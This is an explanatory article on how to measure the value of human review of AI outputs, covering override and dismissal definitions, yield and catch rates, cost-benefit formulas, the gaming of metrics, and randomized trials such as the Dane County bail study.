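# Measuring the value of human interventions in AI-assisted work

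## What is a human intervention, and what can be counted?

Human oversight of automated systems is the practice of having people watch what a machine does and step in when something goes wrong. It has a long history in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, and with artificial intelligence (AI) it has spread to offices, courts and hospitals. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide it into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means tracking the system's behaviour and outputs against some standard. Intervening means acting on what the monitoring finds, by correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case or passing a decision to someone else. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues explain in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stop it or override its output. But people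 who intervene can also introduce errors, so having a human check doesn't show that the check helps.

Suppose an AI agent at an insurance office reads each claim and drafts a letter explaining what the policy covers, and a reviewer reads the draft before it goes to the customer. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording how people and AI agents share work, uses a similar example. Its reviewers can approve a draft, reject it with a reason, replace it with an edited version, abstain, or escalate. From here on, an intervention is any act by which a person stops, changes or replaces what an automated system did or proposed. Of these five options, only rejecting and editing are interventions in themselves. Escalating leads to one only if the colleague who receives the case changes something.

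### Occasions for stepping in

The insurance reviewer reads every letter whether or not anything looks wrong. This is routine review, the easiest setting in which to count interventions, because each output gets a decision and a log can hold all of them. Some offices check only a sample, so their logs cover only that sample. Hospital pharmacists review doctors' prescriptions in the same way, and their field has counted such checks for years. *Impact of Clinical Pharmacist Interventions on Medication Safety and Therapy Optimization* reports 2,441 interventions in 5,815 medication reviews, or 42.0 per 100. That figure measures activity and doesn't show how many of the changes were right.

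In other settings, the system determines when to prompt a person to intervene. For example, prescribing software raises an alert about a dangerous combination of drugs, or an AI agent asks for permission before deleting a file. The log then covers only the cases the system flagged, so it has no record of errors in the rest.

Finally, a person may interrupt an agent unprompted while it is working. The log is least informative about this kind of intervention. It records the interruptions, but a stretch without one could mean that the user was watching and satisfied or that the user was away.

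Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows how these occasions trade off. By default the user approves each action, the agent sometimes stops to ask a question, and the user can interrupt at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. A single count of interventions per session would hide the fact that manual approvals fell while interruptions rose.

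Users also interrupt for different reasons. Anthropic had its own model classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, 7% because the user already had enough help, and 5% because the user had changed the requirements. Many of these interruptions had no wrong output to correct, so a measure that treats them all as attempted corrections will make users who were only in a hurry look like poor judges.

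Interventions also differ in how many outputs they affect. Herrmann's *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* describes a self-parking car whose driver might pause it while children walk past, take over the steering, or tell it to keep a greater distance from obstacles. In a system that handles many cases, changing a threshold like that distance alters many outputs at once, so measuring the effect requires a before-and-after comparison. The measures defined below are for work that arrives in separate outputs, each of which a person either leaves or changes.

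### Two meanings of "override"

Anyone who reads across fields will meet the word "override" in two senses that are close to opposites.

In medicine, a doctor overrides an alert by going ahead with the order despite it. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* defines an override as leaving the order unchanged after the alert, and also includes cases in which the doctor dropped the order but entered the identical prescription again within 48 hours. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that doctors overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts from 2023.

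Researchers who study algorithmic decisions use "override" to mean rejecting a recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, describe judges who override an algorithm's advice about bail. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe child-welfare staff who override a risk score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, uses the word the same way.

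When a doctor overrides an alert, the doctor's original plan stands and the alert has no effect, whereas a judge who overrides a software recommendation replaces it with their own decision. A 90% override rate in a hospital therefore means that the software changes almost nothing, while in a courtroom it would mean that judges decide against the software nearly every time. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) conflate these two kinds of override in *Learning from Disagreement*. They open with the 46% to 96% range of override rates for medication alerts, then treat an override as a clinician's considered choice of a different action from the one an AI recommended.

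Doctors override many medical alerts without disagreeing with them. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of a blood-pressure alert, doctors overrode 59.6% of 1,243 firings. The most common reason they gave (22.7% of all firings) was that they would measure the blood pressure again, which is a sensible response to a high reading.

From here on, an override is a person's decision against the system's recommendation. Closing or ignoring an alert without acting on it is a dismissal, even if medical papers call it something else. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* similarly counts placing an order or documenting a diagnosis as a response to an alert, but not acknowledging, deferring or dismissing it. One borderline case is Herrmann's plant operator, who ignores a warning about a failing pump to see whether the prediction comes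 true. Herrmann's taxonomy classifies this as rejecting the AI's output, but here it counts as a deliberate dismissal.

A dismissal rate can't be read as an error rate. In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the dismissals appropriate. Whether a dismissal is appropriate depends largely on the quality of the alert. Positive predictive value measures that quality as the share of alerts that point to a real problem. If that share is 10%, a perfectly attentive doctor dismisses nine alerts in ten, but a doctor worn down by alert fatigue might dismiss just as many.

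### The outcome table

Suppose the insurance office's AI drafts 1,000 letters and 60 of them are wrong. The reviewer changes 80 letters. Of those changes, 36 turn a wrong letter into a right one and 4 replace one wrong letter with another. Another 16 turn a right letter into a wrong one, and 24 turn a right letter into a different letter that is equally right. Every letter falls into one of six rows.

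| AI's draft | Reviewer | Final letter | Number | Name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Leaves it | Right | 900 | Correct acceptance |
| Right | Changes it | Right | 24 | Neutral change |
| Right | Changes it | Wrong | 16 | Harmful override |
| Wrong | Changes it | Right | 36 | Correction |
| Wrong | Changes it | Wrong | 4 | Failed correction |
| Wrong | Leaves it | Wrong | 20 | Missed error |

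All the basic measures come from these rows. In this example, each of the 80 interventions is also an override because the reviewer decided against the draft.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate of errors | Wrong outputs ÷ all outputs | 60/1,000 = 6% |
| Override rate | Overrides ÷ all outputs | 80/1,000 = 8% |
| Intervention yield | Corrections ÷ all interventions | 36/80 = 45% |
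| Catch rate | Corrections ÷ all the system's errors | 36/60 = 60% |
| Harmful override share | Harmful overrides ÷ all interventions | 16/80 = 20% |
| Accuracy without the reviewer | Right drafts ÷ all outputs | 940/1,000 = 94% |
| Accuracy with the reviewer | Right final letters ÷ all outputs | 960/1,000 = 96% |

The gain of two percentage points is measured against a baseline, the alternative with which one compares the human check. Here the baseline is the AI left alone. Only corrections and harmful overrides move accuracy, so the gain is (36 − 16)/1,000. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, write the same sum in a more useful form:

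change in accuracy = override rate × (yield − harmful override share)

With the numbers above, 8% × (45% − 20%) = 2 percentage points. They call the two shares the "rescue rate" and the "regression rate". In their study, AI methods make the overrides by replacing one answer to a mathematics problem with another. No person is involved, but the accounting is identical.

Counting corrections and harmful overrides separately is useful even when the accuracy is known. In one of Ma and Zhang's comparisons, a model wrote eight programs per problem, and if enough of them gave the same answer, that answer replaced the original. With a threshold of five programs, 2.81 cases in every 100 went from wrong to right and 0.67 went from right to wrong. With a threshold of six, the figures were 2.59 and zero. Accuracy rose by similar amounts (2.15 and 2.59 points), but only the lower threshold replaced right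 answers with wrong ones. In the insurance office, those cases would be customers harmed by the check itself.

The table has six rows because a letter can be wrong in many ways and right in several. Yes-or-no decisions need only four, since reversing a wrong answer always gives the right one. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses this four-row version. In its example, the AI makes ten recommendations, three of them wrong, and a person overrides three. The AI alone would have been 70% accurate. With the overrides, accuracy is 100% if they correct all three errors, 80% if they correct two, 60% if they correct one, and 40% if they correct none. The override rate is 30% in every case, so you can't tell from it alone whether the person helped.

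In the four-row case, every override is either a correction or harmful, so the person improves accuracy only if the yield is above 50%. The insurance reviewer improves accuracy with a yield of only 45% because 28 of the 80 changes did not affect accuracy.

Of those 28 changes, the 24 neutral ones take up the reviewer's time, and some will be matters of taste, but they can still be informative. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* has reviewers mark whether an edit kept the agent's underlying decision, which is useful because it helps separate faults that need different repairs. If reviewers keep rewording letters about one policy clause without changing the verdict, the agent probably decides correctly but explains badly. If they keep changing the verdict, the clause may be ambiguous or the agent may lack context.

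### Yield, precision and other names

"Intervention yield" is not a standard term. The nearest standard term is precision, the share of the items a classifier flags as positive that really are positive. Recall is the share of all real positives that the classifier flags. If each of the reviewer's 80 changes counts as a judgment that the draft was wrong, 40 of those judgments were correct. The reviewer's precision in detecting errors is therefore 40/80, or 50%, and recall is 40/60, or 67%. Yield and catch rate include only changes that also put the letter right. Four of the 40 did not, so yield is 36/80, or 45%, and catch rate is 36/60, or 60%. Yield equals precision and catch rate equals recall when every error that is spotted is also fixed.

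Recent papers on AI overseers, which are programs that watch other AI agents and step in, report similar shares under several names. *Sentry* (2026) reports a "helpful rate", the fraction of 113 interventions that human annotators judged locally helpful. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) sorts 242 interventions on a coding agent into 109 beneficial, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. The beneficial share is 45%, which happens to match the insurance reviewer's.

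These shares measure different things. The coding study judged each intervention only on what was known beforehand, because bad guidance can look good if the work that follows happens to go well. *CANDID* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer, uses the final result. It counts a changed decision as a true positive if the task then succeeds and a false positive if it fails. A check on whether the agent had really finished its task produced 132 true positives and 101 false positives, a precision of 57%. Some of the 132 tasks might have succeeded without the change, so 57% is not exactly the share of changes that were corrections.

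The unit of counting also matters. The 109 beneficial interventions in the coding study were single steps. Counted by whole tasks, the overseer turned eight failures into successes and one success into a failure, which raised the number solved from 15 to 22 out of 50. Both counts are correct, but a yield per step is not comparable to a yield per task.

Some popular measures ignore correctness. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of pharmaceutical care in adult critically ill patients* reports that 351 of 393 pharmacist interventions (89.31%) were accepted, which measures agreement. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found little consensus on what to measure. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight how often they switched to its answer, but neither figure shows whether the advice was good.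 In most of the 22, participants also answered on their own before seeing the AI's answer. This adds a column to the outcome table and separates people who were persuaded by the advice from people who already agreed with it. Few workplaces can collect that first answer, because the draft usually exists before the reviewer starts.

### Why yield needs the catch rate beside it

A second reviewer might check the same 1,000 letters and make only one change, which is correct. The yield is 1/1, or 100%. The catch rate is 1/60, under 2%, and 59 wrong letters go out to customers. Accuracy rises from 94% to 94.1%. A manager who ranked the two reviewers by yield would put this one first.

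At the opposite extreme, a third reviewer rewrites all 1,000 letters, fixing all 60 errors and introducing none. The catch rate and final accuracy are both 100%, but the yield is only 6% because just 60 of the letters needed correcting. A low yield can therefore come from a careless reviewer or a very thorough one. The catch rate and the harmful override share distinguish the two. Whether the thoroughness was worth paying for depends on the costs.

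The catch rate is much harder to get than the yield. To compute the yield, someone has to judge the 80 letters that the reviewer changed, which the log already lists. To compute the catch rate, someone also has to find the 20 errors among the 920 letters that nobody changed, by rechecking those letters or at least a sample of them. This also requires a workable standard of what counts as wrong, which trained judges can often supply. In the *Sentry* audit, the annotators agreed in 94.5% of 200 cases on whether an intervention was needed, before discussing their differences.

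The table records the 900 correct letters that the reviewer left untouched as correct acceptances, but a reviewer who approved every letter unread would have accepted the same 900. Singh and colleagues describe a clinician who accepts 95% of an AI's recommendations out of habit, which looks the same in the records as informed agreement.

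## When is an intervention worth its cost?

The insurance reviewer's net gain was 20 right letters in every 1,000. Whether that is worth paying for depends on what a wrong letter costs and on how much of the reviewer's time it takes to prevent one. A short formula puts these together:

value of review = corrections × benefit − harmful overrides × harm − outputs reviewed × cost of reviewing one

Suppose a wrong letter costs the office $200, whether the AI or the reviewer introduced the mistake, and reviewing a letter costs $5. The 36 corrections save $7,200 and the 16 harmful overrides cost $3,200, which leaves a gain of $4,000. Reviewing 1,000 letters costs $5,000, so the office loses $1,000 overall. It would break even if a wrong letter cost $250, because the net reduction of 20 wrong letters would then save $5,000.

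Neither yield nor accuracy includes the last term, so it is easy to forget. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. Raising the time a person needs to check an AI flag from 5 minutes to 10 doubled the cost of relying on those flags alone but did not change which errors people could correct. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review in 39.2% of cases and the other in 29.6%.

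### The break-even yield

Once the reviewer has read a letter, the reading time is spent, and what remains is whether to change the letter. Let y be the chance that the change corrects an error and h the chance that it creates one. If B is the benefit of a correction, H the harm of a new error and k the cost of making the change, then the change is worth making when

y × B > h × H + k

In a yes-or-no decision h = 1 − y, and solving for y gives the break-even yield:

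y > (H + k) ÷ (B + H)

If making the change takes almost no effort and the two kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the same as for accuracy. If an uncorrected error is four times as bad as a new one, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 20%.

Medicine has long used the same reasoning. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Decision curve analysis uses this ratio to weigh true positives against false positives. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the idea to a formula by Peirce, which multiplies true positives by a profit, subtracts false positives multiplied by a loss, and divides the result by the number of cases. The formula has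 no term for the cost of testing everybody, so it can justify acting on a test result but not running the test.

The insurance case depends on that distinction. A fifth of the reviewer's changes do harm, so with equal costs (and ignoring k) the changes are worth making if the yield exceeds 20%. At the actual yield of 45%, an average change gains (0.45 − 0.20) × $200 = $50. But the office spends $5,000 on checking to find 80 letters to change, or $62.50 per change, so the checking loses money overall. To cover its cost, the reviewer would need 41 corrections among the 80 changes, a yield of about 51%.

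An average can also hide changes that aren't worth making. Of the reviewer's 36 corrections, 32 might come from the 40 changes the reviewer felt sure about and 4 from the 40 guesses. If most of the harmful overrides were among the guesses, the office would do better without the guesses.

Few offices know the exact cost of a wrong letter, such as $200. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) recommends comparing tests across a range of preferences instead of fixing one. The insurance office can similarly compute the $250 break-even figure first and then ask whether a wrong letter plausibly costs more than that, which is much easier than estimating the exact cost.

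### When the AI is too good to check

The formula can also be turned around to find how accurate the AI must be before review stops paying. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives such a rule for software that reads fields in financial documents. Review pays only if the chance that the AI is right is below

1 − error rate after review − (cost of review ÷ loss from an error)

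After review, 4% of the insurance letters are still wrong, so the threshold is 1 − 0.04 − 5/200, or 93.5%. The AI is right 94% of the time, just above the threshold, so review is not quite worth its cost. The threshold rises with the loss from an error, so a letter about a flooded house may deserve a review when one about a lost umbrella does not, even if the AI's confidence is the same for both.

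*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) measures the value of review in minutes instead of dollars. Suppose a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error that is there. An error takes ten minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and 600 minutes if it gets through. A minute of checking has about a one-in-five chance of finding an error that is there, and finding it saves 590 minutes. The first minute of checking is therefore worthwhile only if more than 5/590 of drafts, or about 0.85%, contain an error.

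By the same logic, the reviewer should stop once the chance of an undetected error has fallen to 0.85%. A more accurate AI gets the draft to that point sooner, so in Lijo's model it saves checking time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until the AI's own error rate drops below 0.85%. This assumes the reviewer knows the AI's error rate and checks exactly as much as is worthwhile, which few people do.

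Lijo also ran a test in which one AI model drafted 20 financial briefs and a second model checked every figure and found nothing to correct. Using both models cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the second model write the briefs alone. Across the whole study, the drafting model produced 140 briefs without an error, enough to show that its error rate was too low for checking to be worth the cost. No people took part, but the same calculation applies to an office that pays someone to check a nearly faultless system.

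### Weighting by severity

So far we have assumed that every error does the same amount of harm. When the harm varies, the first two terms of the formula become the total loss that corrections prevented and the total loss that harmful overrides caused.

Interventions can be worth their cost even when their yield, the share that prevent harm, is near zero. Suppose an engineer blocks 1,000 file deletions that an AI agent proposes. 999 of the deletions were harmless, and blocking each one wasted $10 of someone's time. The other would have destroyed a customer database worth $1 million. The yield is 0.1%, but the interventions saved a net $1,000,000 − $9,990, or about $990,000. They would break even at a yield of 10 ÷ 1,000,010, or about one in 100,000.

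A reviewer's errors can also be severe. If the reviewer, in one of the 16 harmful overrides, wrongly told a family that their policy excluded flood damage, and the mistake cost $8,000, that override would outweigh all 36 corrections. Gaube and colleagues therefore judge oversight by how much it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm.

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest a simpler weighting, the F-score, which can penalize following a wrong recommendation more than rejecting a right one. It is easy to compute because it needs no dollar figures. But it gives every error of one kind the same weight, so an error affecting the database counts no more than the same kind of error affecting a harmless file.

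Severity weighting is risky because anyone can defend any check by imagining a large enough disaster. Writing out the calculation makes the claim more specific. If each review costs $5, the checking pays for itself if it prevents a $1 million loss at least once in 200,000 reviews. People can then argue about whether disasters are that common, although a log of a few thousand reviews is too small to settle the question.

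### Effects that yield leaves out

Delay is the easiest cost to add. The 940 letters that were already correct had to wait for a review that could not improve them and might have introduced errors. If the wait costs $1 a letter, the cost of review rises to $6,000 and the break-even cost of an error rises from $250 to $300. Delay may matter far more in an emergency ward.

The value of learning from an intervention is harder to measure because the benefit comes later. When Google was testing self-driving cars, it set conservative thresholds for handing control back to the driver. In a report quoted by Automotive Fleet, the company said it wanted to gather as much data as it safely could and was not trying to minimise these handovers. Even an unnecessary handover could help engineers improve the software.

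Successful learning also lowers the yield. Suppose the reviewer's notes help the insurance office fix a badly worded template, and the AI's errors fall from 60 to 30. If the reviewer still catches the same share of errors and changes correct letters as often as before, 18 of the reviewer's 60 changes are now corrections, a yield of 30% instead of 45%. Customers receive 28 wrong letters instead of 40, but a manager who looked only at the yield would think the reviewer had got worse. The manager might still be right to reduce checking, since the 18 corrections now barely exceed the 16 harmful overrides.

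Deterrence works in a similar way. Staff who know that a colleague will read the letter may take more care over the notes they give the AI, and the errors they avoid never appear in the log as corrections.

Finally, a customer may want a person who can explain the decision and answer for it, and in some settings the law requires one. Having this person is valuable even when they leave the decision unchanged, as long as they had the power to change it. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can otherwise shift blame for a failure onto overseers who had little power to prevent it.

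### Following the AI often and following it in the right cases

A manager who finds that review isn't worthwhile will probably try to change how people use the AI, for instance by adding explanations to its recommendations. Schoeffer and colleagues argue that anyone judging such a change should separate how often people follow the AI from whether they follow it in the right cases.

They illustrate this with a hypothetical experiment. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 70 of them right. Without explanations, people follow half the recommendations and can't tell the right ones from the wrong ones, so their decisions are right 50% of the time. Two kinds of explanation each raise that to 60%.

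| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendations followed | 50 | 30 | 90 |
| Correct acceptances | 35 | 30 | 60 |
| Missed errors | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Corrections | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Harmful overrides | 35 | 40 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Intervention yield | 30% | 43% | 0% |

With explanation A, people override the AI more often and catch all its errors, but they also reject 40 correct recommendations. With explanation B, they mostly follow the AI, and the few overrides they make are all harmful. Accuracy rises with B only because people override less. Both groups remain below the 70% accuracy that the AI would have reached alone.

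Which explanation is better depends on the costs. If a correction is worth $200 and a harmful override costs $200, both groups lose $2,000 compared with the AI alone, before counting their time. If a correction is worth $400 instead, the group with explanation A gains $4,000 and the other group still loses $2,000.

To measure whether people follow the AI in the right cases, Schoeffer and colleagues compare people's accuracy with the worst and best possible for the number of recommendations they followed. People who follow 30 of these recommendations can score from 0% to 60%, so explanation A, at 60%, gets the top mark of 1. People who follow 90 can score from 60% to 80%, so explanation B, also at 60%, gets 0. The mark can mislead, because people can get a 1 while rejecting 40 right recommendations. Choosing well which recommendations to override can't make up for overriding too many. If an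 AI is 90% accurate, anyone who follows fewer than 80% of its recommendations will do worse than the AI alone.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had a similar result. Explanations highlighting task-relevant features raised the share of recommendations people followed from 59.6% to 61.0%, while explanations highlighting gendered features lowered it to 56.5%. Accuracy fell slightly, from 59.5% to 56.9% with the task-relevant explanations and to 58.0% with the gendered ones. These differences are small, but reporting accuracy alone would have missed the explanations' opposite effects on how often people followed recommendations.

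### What to measure

The seminar report by Langer and colleagues proposes assessing the organisation by its documentation, costs and overall indicators of success. It would assess overseers by their knowledge, motivation, efficiency and mental workload, and the software that supports them by how well it detects problems. It also proposes measuring the AI's performance with and without oversight, and judging interventions on effectiveness and efficiency, including how long a problem takes to resolve and whether the overseer followed the protocol.

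The comparison with and without oversight matters most here because it gives the net gain of 20 letters, which can then be weighed against the costs. Most of the other measures help explain a poor result. For example, a heavy workload might account for missed errors. Following the protocol is weaker evidence, since a reviewer can follow every step and still approve a wrong letter. The working group gives no method for combining its measures into a single value, so an organisation still has to decide what an error costs.

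### When a measure becomes a target

Rewarding people for a high yield discourages doubtful but useful interventions. Suppose the insurance reviewer is considering a change to a letter that has a 30% chance of fixing an error and a 10% chance of creating one. The change is worth (0.30 − 0.10) × $200 = $40 on average, but it will probably lower the 45% yield, so a reviewer whose bonus depends on yield won't make it.

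A high yield can be a warning sign, as breast screening shows. *Applying the “positive predictive value–recall diagram” to monitor performance* (Geertse, Tetteroo and colleagues, 2025) covers 12 groups of Dutch radiologists, who call women back for further tests when a scan looks suspicious. In repeat screenings in 2015, one group called back only 1.1% of women, and 54.3% of those had cancer, the highest yield in the study. Auditors advised the group to call back more women because they suspected it was missing cancers. The callback rate then rose, and by 2019 the group was finding more cancers per 1,000 women. The study had no comparison group, so the advice may not have caused these increases, but the auditors were right not to treat the high yield as proof of good work.

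Rewarding the number of interventions has the opposite effect. The insurance reviewer could reword 200 letters that were already good and look very productive, while customers gained nothing and a few of the rewrites introduced mistakes. Gaube and colleagues describe a third pressure, productivity targets that reward people for accepting the AI's outputs quickly.

A low number of interventions is a poor target as well. California used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report how often the autonomous mode disengaged, including when test drivers took over for safety. Companies that wanted a low count had a reason to tell drivers to wait longer before taking the wheel. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), new rules ended these reports, and companies must now report system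 failures in which a test driver took over, cars stranded in traffic, hard braking during tests and total miles driven. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old count included precautionary and routine interventions, while the new one focuses on failures relevant to safety.

Using several measures together makes gaming harder. For example, a radiologist who calls back only the obvious cases will miss others, which lowers the number of cancers found per 1,000 women. *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening* found that 10 of the 11 breast-screening guidelines it reviewed used that number and all 11 used the callback rate, but only 7 used the yield.

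Offices that use AI can also test reviewers' attention. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends planting known errors and tracking how many the reviewer catches. It also recommends tracking review times, queue length, and how the override rate compares with the machine's measured error rate, since a reviewer who never overrides a system known to make mistakes is not really reviewing. Unlike a yield target, planted errors reward people for finding faults even when they are unsure. As with any catch rate, the result should be reported with the number of harmful overrides.

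## How can we know what would have happened without the human?

This question is fairly easy to answer for the insurance office, because the AI's draft stays on file after the reviewer changes it. An expert can read both versions and judge which was right.

This is much harder to know for bail decisions. Before a trial, a judge decides whether to release a defendant or keep them in jail, sometimes with a recommendation from a risk score. If the judge releases the defendant, the court later finds out whether the police arrested them for a new crime. If the judge jails them, nobody learns what they would have done if released. So when a score recommends release and the judge jails the defendant anyway, whether that was right depends on whether the defendant would have offended, which no record shows.

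### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers call this the selective labels problem because a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Banks face it too, since they never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid a loan.

We can't learn what would have happened without the human just by collecting more cases. Suppose two judges each release 700 defendants and jail 300, and 20% of the defendants each judge releases commit a new crime. If the first judge is good at spotting who is dangerous and the second can't tell, then perhaps 60% of the people the first judge jailed would have offended if released, compared with 20% for the second. Their court records would look identical, even though the first judge stopped 180 people from offending and the second stopped 60.

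Adjusting for age, charge and criminal record helps only partly, because judges also react to things no dataset contains, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom. A convincing study needs similar cases that were treated differently for a reason unrelated to the cases themselves, ideally a lottery.

### Letting the system act alone

The strongest design is to let the system's output take effect without human review in a random share of cases. The insurance office could send 200 randomly chosen letters out of its 1,000 unreviewed, and later have an expert grade both the reviewed and unreviewed letters. Because the letters were assigned at random, any difference in error rates beyond sampling noise comes from the review. The office can also compare complaints and delays, which don't appear in a log of corrections.

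In many settings, researchers can't randomly remove the human. The law may require a person to make the final decision, and few courts would let software jail people by itself. Removing the human can also be reckless. An engineer who approves an AI agent's file deletions shouldn't skip approvals at random to measure their value, except on a copy of the system.

The trial can also miss the deterrent effect of review. If a fifth of the letters skip review and nobody knows which, staff will still take care over their notes for the AI, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if the office abolished review.

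This design does not remove the problem of selective labels either. Whether software or a judge jails a defendant, we cannot observe what the defendant would have done if released. A comparison is still possible, using arithmetic that the next design also relies on.

### Hiding the recommendation at random

Even when a person must make every final decision, researchers can randomise whether that person sees the system's recommendation. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) work out what such a trial can identify and apply the method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin.

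The judge there chooses between a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit, and cash bail, which requires a deposit before release. A risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the defendant's age and criminal history to predict missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. A fixed formula turns these predictions into a recommendation. The trial computed the recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge in a randomly chosen half.

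A false negative here means giving a signature bond to someone who goes on to commit a new crime. A false positive means requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond. Selective labels hide the false positives, because nobody sees how the people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

An example with invented numbers shows how the method gets around this. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants, and let N be the number in each half who would commit no crime if released on a signature bond. Nobody knows N, but it is the same in both halves, apart from sampling noise, because a lottery formed the two groups.

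| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 550 | 520 |
| Signature bond, new crime (false negative) | 150 | 130 |
| Cash bail, would have committed no crime (false positive) | N − 550 | N − 520 |
| Cash bail, would have committed a crime | 850 − N | 870 − N |

The first two rows come from court records. Showing the judge the score reduced false negatives by 20. The number of false positives is unknown in both columns, and without the score it could be anything from 0 to 300. But the difference between the columns is (N − 520) − (N − 550) = 30, whatever N is. With the score, the judge therefore made 30 more false positives and 20 fewer false negatives, a net increase of 10 errors per 1,000 cases. The study can measure this change exactly, apart from sampling noise, but not the total number of errors in either half.

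An ordinary trial that compared only crime rates would have led to the opposite conclusion. It would have shown an apparent success, because new crimes by people on signature bonds fell from 150 to 130, but it would have left out the 50 additional people from whom the judge demanded cash.

The method assumes that the score affects the defendant only through the judge's decision. This would fail if a judge told defendants their scores and that changed how they behaved. The method also assumes that showing the score in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in another. Under the framework, whether a decision is correct depends only on what would happen on a signature bond. Cash bail therefore counts as correct for someone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if they would commit the same crime after paying cash bail.

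### Why the AI alone can only be bounded

This comparison measures what the score adds to the judge's decisions. Measuring the judge's own contribution requires comparing the judge with the score acting alone, but no defendant in the trial had bail set that way. Much of that comparison is still possible because the recommendation is on file for every case.

When the judge and the score agree, replacing one with the other doesn't change the number of errors, even if nobody knows whether their shared decision was right. Suppose that in the half without the score, they disagree in 300 of the 1,000 cases. In 220 of these, the score recommends cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond. Court records show that 170 of these 220 people committed no crime and 50 did. In these cases, using the score alone would have added 170 false positives and removed 50 false negatives, a net increase of 120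 errors.

In the other 80 cases, the score's recommendation was a signature bond but the judge imposed cash bail, so we don't know whether the defendants would have offended on a signature bond. Following the score alone would have led to 80 more errors than the judge made in these cases if all the defendants would have offended, and 80 fewer if none would have. Overall, following the score alone would therefore have led to between 40 and 200 more errors per 1,000 cases, so the judge did better even at the low end of the range.

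The range narrows as these hidden disagreements become rarer. The other half of the trial can narrow it further, because the two groups are alike and the judge may have released more of the relevant defendants in that half. This method works for any system whose decisions someone can compute afterwards, even one built after the trial.

### The results from Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases. The judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of them, and was usually more lenient. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the judge's error rate, either overall or among men, women, white or non-white defendants.

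The score alone would have produced substantially more false positives (unnecessary cash bail) than the judge. The difference in false negatives (new crimes) was mostly too uncertain to show which did better. Whether the score is worse overall therefore depends on how bad each error is. The data clearly favoured the judge only if a false positive was at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. Below that ratio the result was ambiguous, and the data did not favour the score at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. Comparing the score alone with the judge who had seen it gave similar results, which is the best evidence here that human discretion improved on the machine's recommendation.

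The researchers also gave the same inputs to Llama 3, an old open-weight language model, and it too imposed far more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. The test provides little evidence about current models, but it shows how researchers can use a trial to evaluate a system that was not part of it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues present these data as an illustration of their method. The data are interim and cover about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial, so the final results could differ. The data also come from a single judge, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025), so another judge might use the same score better or worse.

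### When one case affects the next

In Dane County, the judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu argue that someone who sees a recommendation half the time may treat it differently from someone who sees it every time. If so, the trial doesn't measure the effect of adopting the score for all the court's cases.

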